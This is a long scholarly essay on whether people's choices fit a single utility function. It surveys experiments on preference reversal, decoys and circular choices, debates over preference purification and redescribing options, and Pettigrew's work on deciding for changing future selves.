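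The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experimental procedure had caused this result. Perhaps the students had not taken imaginary bets seriously, or had named high prices because they were used to bargaining. In 1979, Grether and Plott published experiments designed to rule out such explanations. With no money at stake, participants who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time. With real money at stake, they did so 70 per cent of the time.

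Researchers call this pattern preference reversal, and it is one of the most reliable findings of its kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic reproduced it in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers playing for their own money. But experience can weaken it. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that people's prices came into line with their choices after several rounds of an auction in which they could see the results. This suggests that some reversals come from unfamiliarity with pricing bets and that people can learn to give more consistent answers in a market, but it doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking beforehand.

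### The other options on offer

Someone who maximises a utility function may switch to a new option if it is better than what she had chosen, but adding that option cannot make her switch to an old one she had passed over. Itamar Simonson and Tversky tested this in 1992 by offering people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When other people were also offered a second, less attractive pen, only 2 per cent chose it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46 per cent. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, because the inferior pen draws people towards the better one.

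The evidence for decoys is less robust than the evidence for wording or pricing. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect appeared fairly reliably when numbers described the options, as in a table of prices and quality scores, but rarely when people saw pictures or tried the products. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had first demonstrated the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other two options and don't already have a strong preference between those two. If they are right, decoys mostly affect people whose ranking was already weak or missing.

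### Hunger and arousal

A person can consistently want a sandwich more when she is hungry than after lunch, since it will do more for her when she is hungry. Her choices are puzzling when her present state influences what she chooses for a time when she will no longer be in that state. The economist George Loewenstein has argued since the 1990s that people in one bodily state have trouble imagining what they will want in another.

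The Amsterdam snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen supports him. Employees chose a snack to be delivered a week later. When delivery was set for late afternoon, 78 per cent of those who were hungry as they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 per cent of those who had just eaten. When it was set for just after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that people know these snacks well and get hungry at predictable times, so the time of day when they choose is hardly a good reason to want a different snack a week later. Weather has a similar effect on shopping. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found that customers were more likely to return winter clothing if they had ordered it on a cold day.

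The best-known experiment on how sexual arousal changes preferences is by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein, who in 2006 asked male students at Berkeley about their likely behaviour, either in an ordinary state or while aroused. The students rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history. The average was 88 in the ordinary state and 69 when aroused. Only 35 men took part and all the questions were hypothetical, so this is much weaker evidence than the studies of wording or of bets.

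### Cycles when nothing else changes

Even if circumstances stay fixed, a person's choices may not form an order. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives the example of someone comparing three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever flat has more advantages, she prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and nearness to nature, and C to E for its commute and nearness to nature. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle.

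In 1969, Tversky tried to produce such circular preferences. He used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Participants saw each chance as a shaded slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and a person who ignored the small difference would choose the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles was too large to ignore, so the same person might prefer the last. Tversky picked 8 of 18 students because they had shown signs of choosing this way, and gave them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight had circular preferences, if a student's preferred gamble in each pair is the one they chose more than half the time.

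In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged that last step. Suppose a person's ranking of three gambles keeps changing, and she ranks them ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Her ranking is consistent at every moment, but over time she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her overall preference looks circular.

A simple test can show whether changing orders could explain a set of choices. A single order can include at most two of the rankings A above B, B above C and C above A. So if a person always chooses according to some order, the percentages of the time she picks A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 200. If she made each of these choices 80 per cent of the time, the total would be 240, and some of her choices must have come from a real circle. Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined Tversky's data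 and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the supposed evidence for circles was compatible with changing orders. Michael Birnbaum has objected that this test can miss real circles when a person's answers are not independent of each other, so the question is still open.

However, this defence of transitivity does little to support the existence of a single utility function. A person whose preference order keeps changing has a utility function at every moment, but that function changes with the order.

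### How close purchases come to a single function

Budget choices give a less artificial test, since people make them whenever they shop. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each and checked the results against GARP, which tests whether one utility function could explain all of a person's choices. In each decision, participants divided points between a blue and a red account. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between blue and red points varied from one decision to the next, as prices vary in a shop.

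Since GARP gives only a pass or a fail, Choi and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score between 0 and 1. The earlier shopper, who spent 10 on each of two bundles when the other would have cost 8, scores 0.8. Her purchases violate GARP, but a single utility function that rises with quantity can rate each purchase at least as high as anything she could have bought for 8 at the time. Her choices fit such a function only if we allow that she may have wasted up to a fifth of her money. A score of 1 requires no such allowance. The score is sensitive to the size of violations rather than their number, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones.

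Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.881, whereas people who picked points at random would have averaged 0.659. About 45 per cent of the participants scored above 0.95, which some economists treat as close enough to utility maximisation, and 23 per cent had no violations at all. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum examined households' supermarket food purchases and also found many violations of the revealed preference axioms, most of them not severe. So a single utility function is a fairly good approximation of how most people choose among simple budgets, but it describes only a minority exactly.

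A score below 1 can have several causes, which the score alone can't distinguish. Choi and colleagues list slips of the hand, miscalculation, rules of thumb, the effects of wording, and a preference ranking that shifts with some hidden factor such as time. They interpret the scores mainly as a measure of decision quality, and have some evidence for this from outside the experiment. Among households with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. That is hard to explain if low scores reflect only reasonable changes of taste, though it is a correlation in fairly noisy survey data.

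A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who puts all her points in the blue account every time scores a perfect 1, even though in many rounds the red account would have given her the same chance of a larger prize. When the researchers adjusted the test to detect such mistakes, the average score fell to 0.733.

### True preferences beneath the errors

Economists often judge what is good for a person by her preferences, which is difficult when those preferences conflict. One response is to treat the conflicts as errors and try to work out what she would choose without them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, asked what people would do if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification,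 following the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

Some choices that seem to show inconsistent preferences are better explained as mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73 per cent, took the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined options, all of them chose the better pair. The people in the first group seem to have preferred more money to less all along, but failed to add up the options.

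The error is much harder to identify in an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler ran in 1990. They gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and offered others a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told you own the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But Infante and colleagues point out that we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

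Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in 2009. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. They discard a circumstance only if independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options in it. Suppose a woman would choose a mug over $3 but not over $4, and once she owned the mug, would sell it for $8 but not for $7. Their method ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against amounts from $4 to $7. This avoids guessing her true valuation. However, the ranking is incomplete, so no ordinary utility function can represent it, and the more her choices depend on circumstance, the fewer options it can rank against each other.

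### Preferences made at the moment of choice

Many psychologists, including Lichtenstein and Slovic, drew the more radical conclusion that people often have no ranking until someone asks for one, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, asking for a price makes people think about dollars, asking for a choice makes them think about the odds, and neither answer reveals a preference they already had. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review this research in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. They also cite evidence that making a choice can change later preferences, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

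Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, is one account of how circumstances might change preferences. Suppose option A pays 200 in the first of two events and −200 in the second, and option B pays −500 in the first and 500 in the second. While a person thinks about the first event, A gains on B, and while she thinks about the second, B gains on A. Her attention moves between the events until one option's lead is large enough, and she chooses that option. Anything that directs her attention, such as a bold label or hunger, can therefore change her choice.

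But the theory keeps some underlying values. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a forum post that summarises the theory, notes that even this model assumes fixed payoffs, although real people also change how much they value the results. A person can therefore construct her choice on the spot from fairly stable values. That fits the evidence better than the extreme versions of either view. Nobody chose the worse pair of gambles once the totals were visible, whereas decoys seem to work best on people with no firm preference.

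### The dispute about an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats each person as having a perfectly rational agent inside her, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its wishes. Their example is Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. To find his true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If the facts about health and enjoyment, together with his own concerns, settled which food was better, SuperReasoner would choose it. But they may not settle it, and nobody has produced a method of reasoning that always would. In that case SuperReasoner can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making an error of reasoning, so Joe's choice might still depend on the display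 even if all his errors were removed.

One could insist that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking and would therefore fill the gap somehow. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, described doing something like this. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, a combination that violates his own axioms. He saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that people can settle conflicts this way, but they see no reason to think that Savage's answer was the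 only correct one. Someone else with the same inclinations might have reversed the first preference instead.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that he really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe may regret the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. He cares about health and about small pleasures, and how he weighs them depends on where he is. If we ask him which mood represents his true self, his answer may also depend on where we ask. Hausman also suggested measuring preferences in an unbiased setting, but preference reversal makes it hard to say which setting is unbiased, since choosing and pricing both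 seem fair but give different results.

Hausman's example is convincing for someone whose regrets are consistent, as many smokers' are, but not for everyone who sometimes eats cake. Hausman also denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking, which concedes much of what his critics need for their argument.

Thoma offers purifiers a better defence, then argues that it fails too. On this defence, a purified preference is the one a person ought to have, given everything she wants and cares about, whether or not she already has it. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that there is one particular set each person ought to have. Someone torn between a small, tasteful flat near her work and a large, tacky one near the woods may be free to settle on either. Until she does, there is no fact about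 which is better for her by her own lights, so an economist who calculates an exact answer is claiming more precision than her wishes support.

It is still possible to fit a consistent utility function to inconsistent choices for a practical purpose. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor who has to decide for a patient might reasonably do this, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. Thoma worries about officials doing the same for a whole population. Where people's own wishes don't settle a question, whoever builds the model has to settle it, and may well do so according to their own idea of a good life.

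## Whether redescribing the options makes any choices consistent

Redescription accepts a person's choices and describes the options in finer detail, so that choices that looked inconsistent no longer concern the same options. Economists who purify preferences instead keep the options as they are and correct the choices. Suppose a guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices conflict if an apple is always the same option, but not if taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. Redescription works so well that it may be able to make any choices consistent.

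### Menus that change an option

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used the example of a guest offered apples to attack the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. With one apple in the bowl, the guest takes nothing. With two, she takes an apple, although she could still have taken nothing. No utility function over "nothing" and "an apple" fits both choices. But she may rank taking an apple and leaving another first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 then fit both choices.

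*Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* (Isaac, 1997) discusses another of Sen's guests, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100 and 120 grams, she takes the smaller. If her host adds a 140-gram slice, she takes the 120-gram one instead. An observer who knows only the weights will find her choices erratic, but could predict all of them after learning that it is rude to take the largest slice.

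In Sen's third case, a woman would go to an acquaintance's house for tea, but stays at home once he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains this by distinguishing tea in a house without drugs from tea in a house where people take cocaine. Suppose the first has a utility of 10, the second 2, and staying at home 5. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is free of drugs, going to tea has an expected utility of 9.2, so she goes. The offer convinces her that people there take cocaine, which lowers the expected utility to 2, so she stays at home. As in the umbrella example, her choice changes because her beliefs change, while her preferences stay the same.

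Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura accept this, but they don't treat the last apple as a different option from any other apple. They list the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the last apple, and ask whether the person picks the best of what remains. The guest can then always prefer an apple to nothing, and she leaves the last one because the norm forbids taking it. But they place no limit on what a norm may forbid, so an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing a norm against everything the person didn't choose.

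### One function for every time and circumstance

The woman with the piano can also have a single utility function, if it depends on when she ranks the options.

| Activity that evening | Utility as judged at breakfast | Utility as judged at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the piano | 2 | 1 |
| Watching television | 1 | 2 |

The description has to include when she ranks the activities. Adding only the date of the activity would not be enough, because both times she ranks the same two activities for the same evening. The date is enough in Strotz's example of birthday champagne.

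The description of an option can also include hunger, wording and other circumstances, which gives a function u(option, time, circumstance). Redescribing the options can remove circular preferences too. The person in Thoma's example prefers flat D to flat C, E to D, and C to E. If C counts as one option when the alternative is E and as another when the alternative is D, she can rank the options from best to worst without a circle: C-rather-than-E, E, D, C-rather-than-D.

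Redescribing the options this way, however, makes anyone's choices consistent. If we assign 1 to whatever a person chooses on each occasion and 0 to everything else she could have chosen, she always maximises the resulting function, even if she decides by rolling dice. Any choice is compatible with such a function, and we can't use it to predict her choices tomorrow, because tomorrow's options all count as new and have no numbers yet. Likewise, the shopper whose two purchases violated GARP would pass the test if each day's goods counted as different goods, since she could never have bought the second day's bundle on the first day.

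The table also contains less information about the woman's preferences than it seems to, because it is really two utility functions side by side, one for breakfast and one for nine o'clock. Multiplying both nine o'clock numbers by 100 would change none of her choices, since she never has to choose between an activity as judged at breakfast and one as judged at nine.

Isaac argues that utility maximisation has empirical content because economists limit what can provide utility. The redescription of the polite guest's options has such limits. If she dislikes taking the last of anything, she should also leave the last pear, and if she takes it, that counts against the explanation.

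### Broome's dilemma

Redescription is a bigger problem for philosophers who think that consistency is all reason demands of preferences. David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational by itself, but adds that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. For example, they must not run in a circle. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argued that this position is untenable.

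His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be a cowardly way to avoid the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains would merely be cultured. His preferences are circular, yet they make sense. A Humean who wants to call him rational can remove the circle by treating staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different option from staying at home when he could only have gone to Rome.

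If the Humean allows this distinction, it is hard to see which others she can reject. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. His preferences can also be made consistent, by treating buying Fiat over Renault and buying Fiat over Volkswagen as different outcomes. If every such distinction is legitimate, the rule against circular preferences excludes nothing, and the moderate Humean becomes an extreme one who allows any pattern of choices.

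She could instead count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or she could let Maurice draw any distinction he likes but require him to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Under either rule, reason forbids some preferences regardless of what else the person prefers, which a Humean denies.

Broome is not a Humean and accepted such limits. In his view, if it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains, that makes staying at home a worse outcome, and Maurice may count it separately. Filipović objects that this test is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend the weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down the real ones. To know whether the silliness makes the outcome worse, we would first have to know whether it is reasonable for him to care about it,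 but the test was supposed to settle that. It's also hard to say why Herb's hatred doesn't count if Maurice's feeling silly does.

### Replies to the dilemma

In 1996, the philosopher James Dreier replied that consistency still rules out some preferences after the options are redescribed. Maurice now ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must also rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it by asking himself which he would prefer if staying home weren't cowardly. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences are irrational. Dreier would also call Maurice irrational if he had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed but didn't care which alternative he was turning down.

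Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a case where this question leads to the wrong verdict. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She would choose the mountains over home in Dreier's imaginary case too, yet she seems as sensible as Maurice. Dreier could instead ask what she would choose if going to Rome didn't make her homesick. Mamou objects that Mauricette would then have to check every such imaginary comparison before anyone could call her rational.

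Herb is a harder case because he passes the test. He can sincerely say that he would prefer Fiat-rather-than-Renault to Volkswagen, but Filipović still finds his choices just as circular. Dreier shows that the ban on circular preferences rules something out, since a person can give the wrong answer about an imaginary choice, but no real choice can violate it. Broome had already accepted that a moderate Humean might keep this much, but he thought it was too little.

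Mamou's own reply is that decision theory isn't meant to determine which descriptions are acceptable. It starts from a description that includes everything the person cares about, then tests whether her preferences are consistent. Maurice is irrational if he cares only about where he goes, but not if he also cares about cowardice, and he can't claim both. Choosing the right description requires a separate theory, which Mamou hopes others will develop. Filipović answers that this theory will face the same dilemma. If it allows any distinction a person cares about, it has to allow Herb's, and if it excludes Herb's, it places a constraint on his preferences. Mamou concedes that he hasn't shown that Humeans can avoid the problem when choosing a description, so he has moved Broome's problem to that stage without solving it.

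Filipović would rather stop redescribing the options and give up the claim that rational preferences must always be transitive. Whether they must be would then depend on the kind of decision. Maurice's circular preferences could be rational on this view, but it would still have to be settled which decisions require consistency.

### The lotteries that redescription removes

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that redescription also makes strength of preference impossible to measure. He considers someone choosing between careers in the army and the church who, like Jane the electrician, doesn't rank the two. If these are her only options, she regards both as eligible. If she can also have an army career with $500 more pay, that rules out the ordinary army career but not the church. If preferring means being ready to choose, she now prefers the church to the ordinary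 army career, though she had no preference between them before. A defender of utility functions might reply that the ordinary army career is a different option when the better-paid one is available.

But von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs the same outcome, such as the holiday in Cardiff, to appear in many lotteries. If Cardiff counted as a different outcome each time the alternatives changed, the lotteries would have no prize in common, and the method could not be used to measure its utility. One could still assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest, but those numbers would not show how strongly she prefers anything.

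Wedgwood's argument works better against some redescriptions than others. Maurice can imagine a lottery in which one prize is a weekend at home feeling like a coward, because he could feel that way after many different choices, but he can't sensibly put "home when the only alternative is mountaineering" into a lottery with other alternatives. Decision theorists already ask people to imagine some unusual options. As Filipović notes, Savage's theory includes acts that have the same outcome whatever the state of the world, and people rarely get to choose such acts.

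According to Wedgwood, other meanings of "preference" don't help. If preferences are likings, they can conflict even in a rational person, who may be both drawn to a long book and put off by it. If they are judgments about how good each option can be expected to be, they will satisfy the consistency requirements as long as the person's probabilities are coherent. But then expected goodness explains what she should choose, and a utility function that measures her preferences adds nothing to the explanation.

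### Fixed tastes and growing experience

Redescription is less suspect if a theorist decides in advance which facts may enter the description and what effect they have. Stigler and Becker did this in their 1977 paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They assumed that tastes don't change over time or differ much between people, but that a person's past can affect what she gets out of an activity. In their account, people who listen to music want musical appreciation, which they produce by combining time with skill. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music produces more appreciation for an experienced listener than for a beginner.

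Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week. If she listens for *t* hours with skill *S*, her appreciation is *St*, and each remaining hour gives her one unit of other pleasures. Her utility is

2√(*St*) + (10 − *t*),

which is highest when *t* equals *S*. With a skill of 1, she listens for one hour a week. Years later, with a skill of 4, she listens for four. She seems to have come to like music more, but her utility function over appreciation and other pleasures is the same as before. A unit of appreciation used to cost her an hour and now costs fifteen minutes, so she buys more of it. If she were far-sighted, she would have listened for more than an hour at the start, to build skill for later.

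Stigler and Becker explained heroin use in the opposite way. Past use reduces the euphoria a person gets from each dose, which makes euphoria more expensive. If her demand for euphoria falls only a little as its cost rises, she takes more heroin even though she gets less euphoria.

In the music example, the theory rules out some behaviour. Two people with the same income, free time and musical history should listen to about the same amount of music, and someone whose skill and circumstances are steady shouldn't suddenly give up music for chess. But researchers can test these predictions only if they measure skill separately, for instance from records of lessons and past listening. If they infer skill from how much someone listens, they can attribute any change in listening to a hidden gain or loss of skill, and the theory then rules out nothing, like the function made of ones and zeros. Stigler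 and Becker admitted that it was easy to find behaviour their approach couldn't yet explain.

Later work on addiction shows how hard such tests can be. In 1988, Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the theory to people who foresee how today's consumption will affect them, which implies that smokers should cut down now if they expect higher prices next year. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found evidence of this in American cigarette sales in 1994. Ten years later, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to other products and found that milk, eggs and oranges seemed addictive too, so the test provides only weak evidence about cigarettes.

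Accumulated experience also changes too slowly to explain a reversal within one day. The woman with the piano gains or loses almost no musical skill between breakfast and nine in the evening. Tiredness is a more plausible explanation, and one could test it by checking whether she still prefers television on evenings when she is rested.

### Separating goals from mistakes

In Stigler and Becker's account, the listener plans well and gets what she wants. Someone else might explain the same four hours of listening a week as a bad habit she would be better off without. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't settle this kind of disagreement. They were studying how machines might learn what people want, but their result applies to any observer.

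They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, even if it just ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. When the woman turns on the television at nine, she may want to watch it and be acting rationally. She may want to practise and be giving in to temptation. She may hate television and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation can be extended to fit everything she would do in any situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

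Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour would probably not lead to a sensible one. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it. Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The shortest program that does so needs only a few more lines to add that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, so this explanation is nearly as simple as any could be. The same is true of the explanations that she wants nothing or that she gets everything wrong. A more sensible explanation also has to sort her behaviour into goals and mistakes, which they argue probably makes it more complex.

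The explanation in which she always succeeds is the most extreme form of redescription, since it assigns a reward to whatever she does. An observer can reject it only by making assumptions that her behaviour doesn't supply, such as that people usually want more money or that regret is a sign of error. Such assumptions can be reasonable. Hardly anyone would say that Tversky and Kahneman's participants wanted to lose the $10 that their choice of gambles cost them. How simple an explanation is also depends on the programming language used to write it, and the sensible explanation might be the shortest in a language designed around human psychology. But the designer of that language would first have to decide what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make.

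## Choosing when one's values will change

The woman who prefers television at nine in the evening will probably want to practise the piano again by breakfast, but other changes last. Someone who has a child may come to care more about the child than about her earlier friends and projects, and she may know in advance that she will. If her choice would change her values, telling her to choose what she prefers doesn't help, because she has to decide whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would acquire.

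### Choices that change the chooser

In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described what she called big decisions, such as emigrating or having a child, which change the person who makes them and are hard to undo. One of her examples was a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, added that people facing such choices often can't know beforehand what the new life will be like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looked for a rule for these decisions after spending more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

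Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to a childless life and 4 to life as a parent. Becoming a parent would change these to 2 and 12, while staying childless would leave them unchanged. She should stay childless according to her present utilities, but have a child according to the ones she would hold as a parent. She would be glad of whichever choice she made, so she can't decide by asking which one she would later approve of.

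In an example Derek Parfit published in 1984, a person's values change whatever he chooses. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will one day inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he asks her to cancel it. Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thought the wife could reasonably refuse, because in an important sense the middle-aged landowner is not the man she made the promise to.

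In cases of temptation, people tend to side with the earlier plan. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, suggests that this may be because the temptation soon passes. The parent's and the landowner's new preferences will last, so they are harder to dismiss.

### An unchanging function underneath

Some apparent changes of value may not be real. A woman prefers a roller coaster to a steam train at 20, but the train at 90. She may want physical pleasure at both ages, and only her body has changed. Stigler and Becker explained changes of taste in a similar way. Pettigrew accepts that if someone offers the woman, at 20, a ticket to either ride for her ninetieth birthday, she should choose the train, because what matters is what she will enjoy at 90.

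It is harder to say what the prospective parent wants throughout her life. The obvious answer is that she wants to have whatever she prefers at the time, so each period of her life should be judged by the preferences she holds during it. She would rate her life 12 as a parent and 10 if she stayed childless, so by this standard she should have the child. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. By the same reasoning, she should take a pill that made her love counting blades of grass, as long as she would love it enough, however much the idea horrifies her now.

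The rule also works badly for long projects. Pettigrew imagines a woman who badly wants to have written a novel but doesn't much like writing, and who knows that authors stop caring about their novels once they finish them. She would never have the finished novel while she still wanted it, so the rule gives her no reason to start. Yet it seems rational for her to work towards something she values now, just as people work on projects whose results they won't live to see.

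### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what to prefer. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he were a little less like this. He expects spending time with his friend Gail to change him. Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to letting such higher-order preferences decide. If they decide here, Giang should see more of Gail, which is a sensible result.

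Second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, help a prospective parent choose only if parenthood doesn't change them. She might now be glad that she prefers childlessness, but be just as glad that she prefers parenthood once she has a child. She then has to choose between two sets of second-order preferences, and appealing to third-order preferences may only repeat the problem.

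Pettigrew also doubts that second-order preferences deserve priority even when they are stable. Someone who enjoys spy novels but wishes she enjoyed Virginia Woolf could end the conflict by learning to like Woolf or by getting over her embarrassment about the spy novels. Neither solution is more rational unless she has a further reason to trust the wish over the enjoyment.

### One correct function

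If there are objective facts about how good different lives are, a person's values may be her beliefs about those facts. Wedgwood has defended a view like this. The view fits some new parents' reports that holding their baby taught them how important family is.

On this view, changing values need not cause a conflict. Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She believes that the true value of life as a soldier is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and that the value of civilian life is 5. Life as a soldier therefore has an expected value of 5, so she is indifferent between the two. By the age of 30 she will be 90 per cent sure of one value or the other, though she can't predict which. She will then value life as a soldier at either 8.2 or 1.8. These are equally likely and average 5, so her present valuation already takes her future ones into account.

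Someone who can predict which way her beliefs will change has to ask why. A parent may know things about family life that a childless woman can't know, or love for one particular child may have biased the parent. These are ordinary questions about evidence, so she no longer has to choose between two sets of values.

This approach requires a very strong assumption about objective values. Pettigrew accepts that some values are objective, and that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But he finds it implausible that there is an exact fact about how much better it is to study physics than to play in a band. It is easier to believe that the objective facts rule out some values and permit many others, but this doesn't help the prospective parent, since her present values and those she would have as a parent both seem permissible.

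### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's own proposal treats a person as a group of selves, each of which is the person at a particular time, with the values she has then. The present self decides for the group by averaging the selves' utilities, because a self whose values she ignored would have grounds for complaint. She can use her own beliefs rather than an average, since all the selves want accurate beliefs, but she must first allow for anything she knows about what she will believe later.

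Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should lie no further than necessary from the views of the people it covers. Suppose the present self assigns 10 to childlessness and 4 to parenthood, the parent assigns 2 and 12, and someone proposes 5 and 6 as a compromise. A weighted average of 6.5 and 7.5 would be closer to both selves, if we plot each pair as a point and measure straight-line distance. Pettigrew proves that for any proposal that is not a weighted average, some weighted average lies closer to every self. The proof does not determine the weights or which selves to include.

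The outcome can depend on who belongs to the group. Suppose the present self has a weight of 0.6 and the future self 0.4.

| | Childlessness | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the present self | 10 | 4 |
| Utility for the self who became a parent | 2 | 12 |
| Average over both possible selves | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Average over the selves who exist on that path | 10 | 7.2 |

If both possible selves count whichever life she chooses, parenthood comes out slightly ahead. But if she stays childless, the parent will never exist. Her future self will still rate a childless life 10, so the average over the selves who exist on that path is 10, and childlessness comes out ahead.

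Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist on the path taken. For each possible course of events, his theory averages only the utilities the person would have at each time if it happened. This fits his argument in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that future selves matter because present decisions affect them. Staying childless can't harm the parent someone would otherwise have become, because that parent never exists. Counting every possible self would also have odd results. A person's ordinary life would lose value because a self she would have become only by joining a cult would disapprove of it.

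His rule favors parenthood only if the parent's weight is above 0.75. She would be a parent for decades, and each later period of her life adds another self to the average, so this threshold is less extreme than it sounds.

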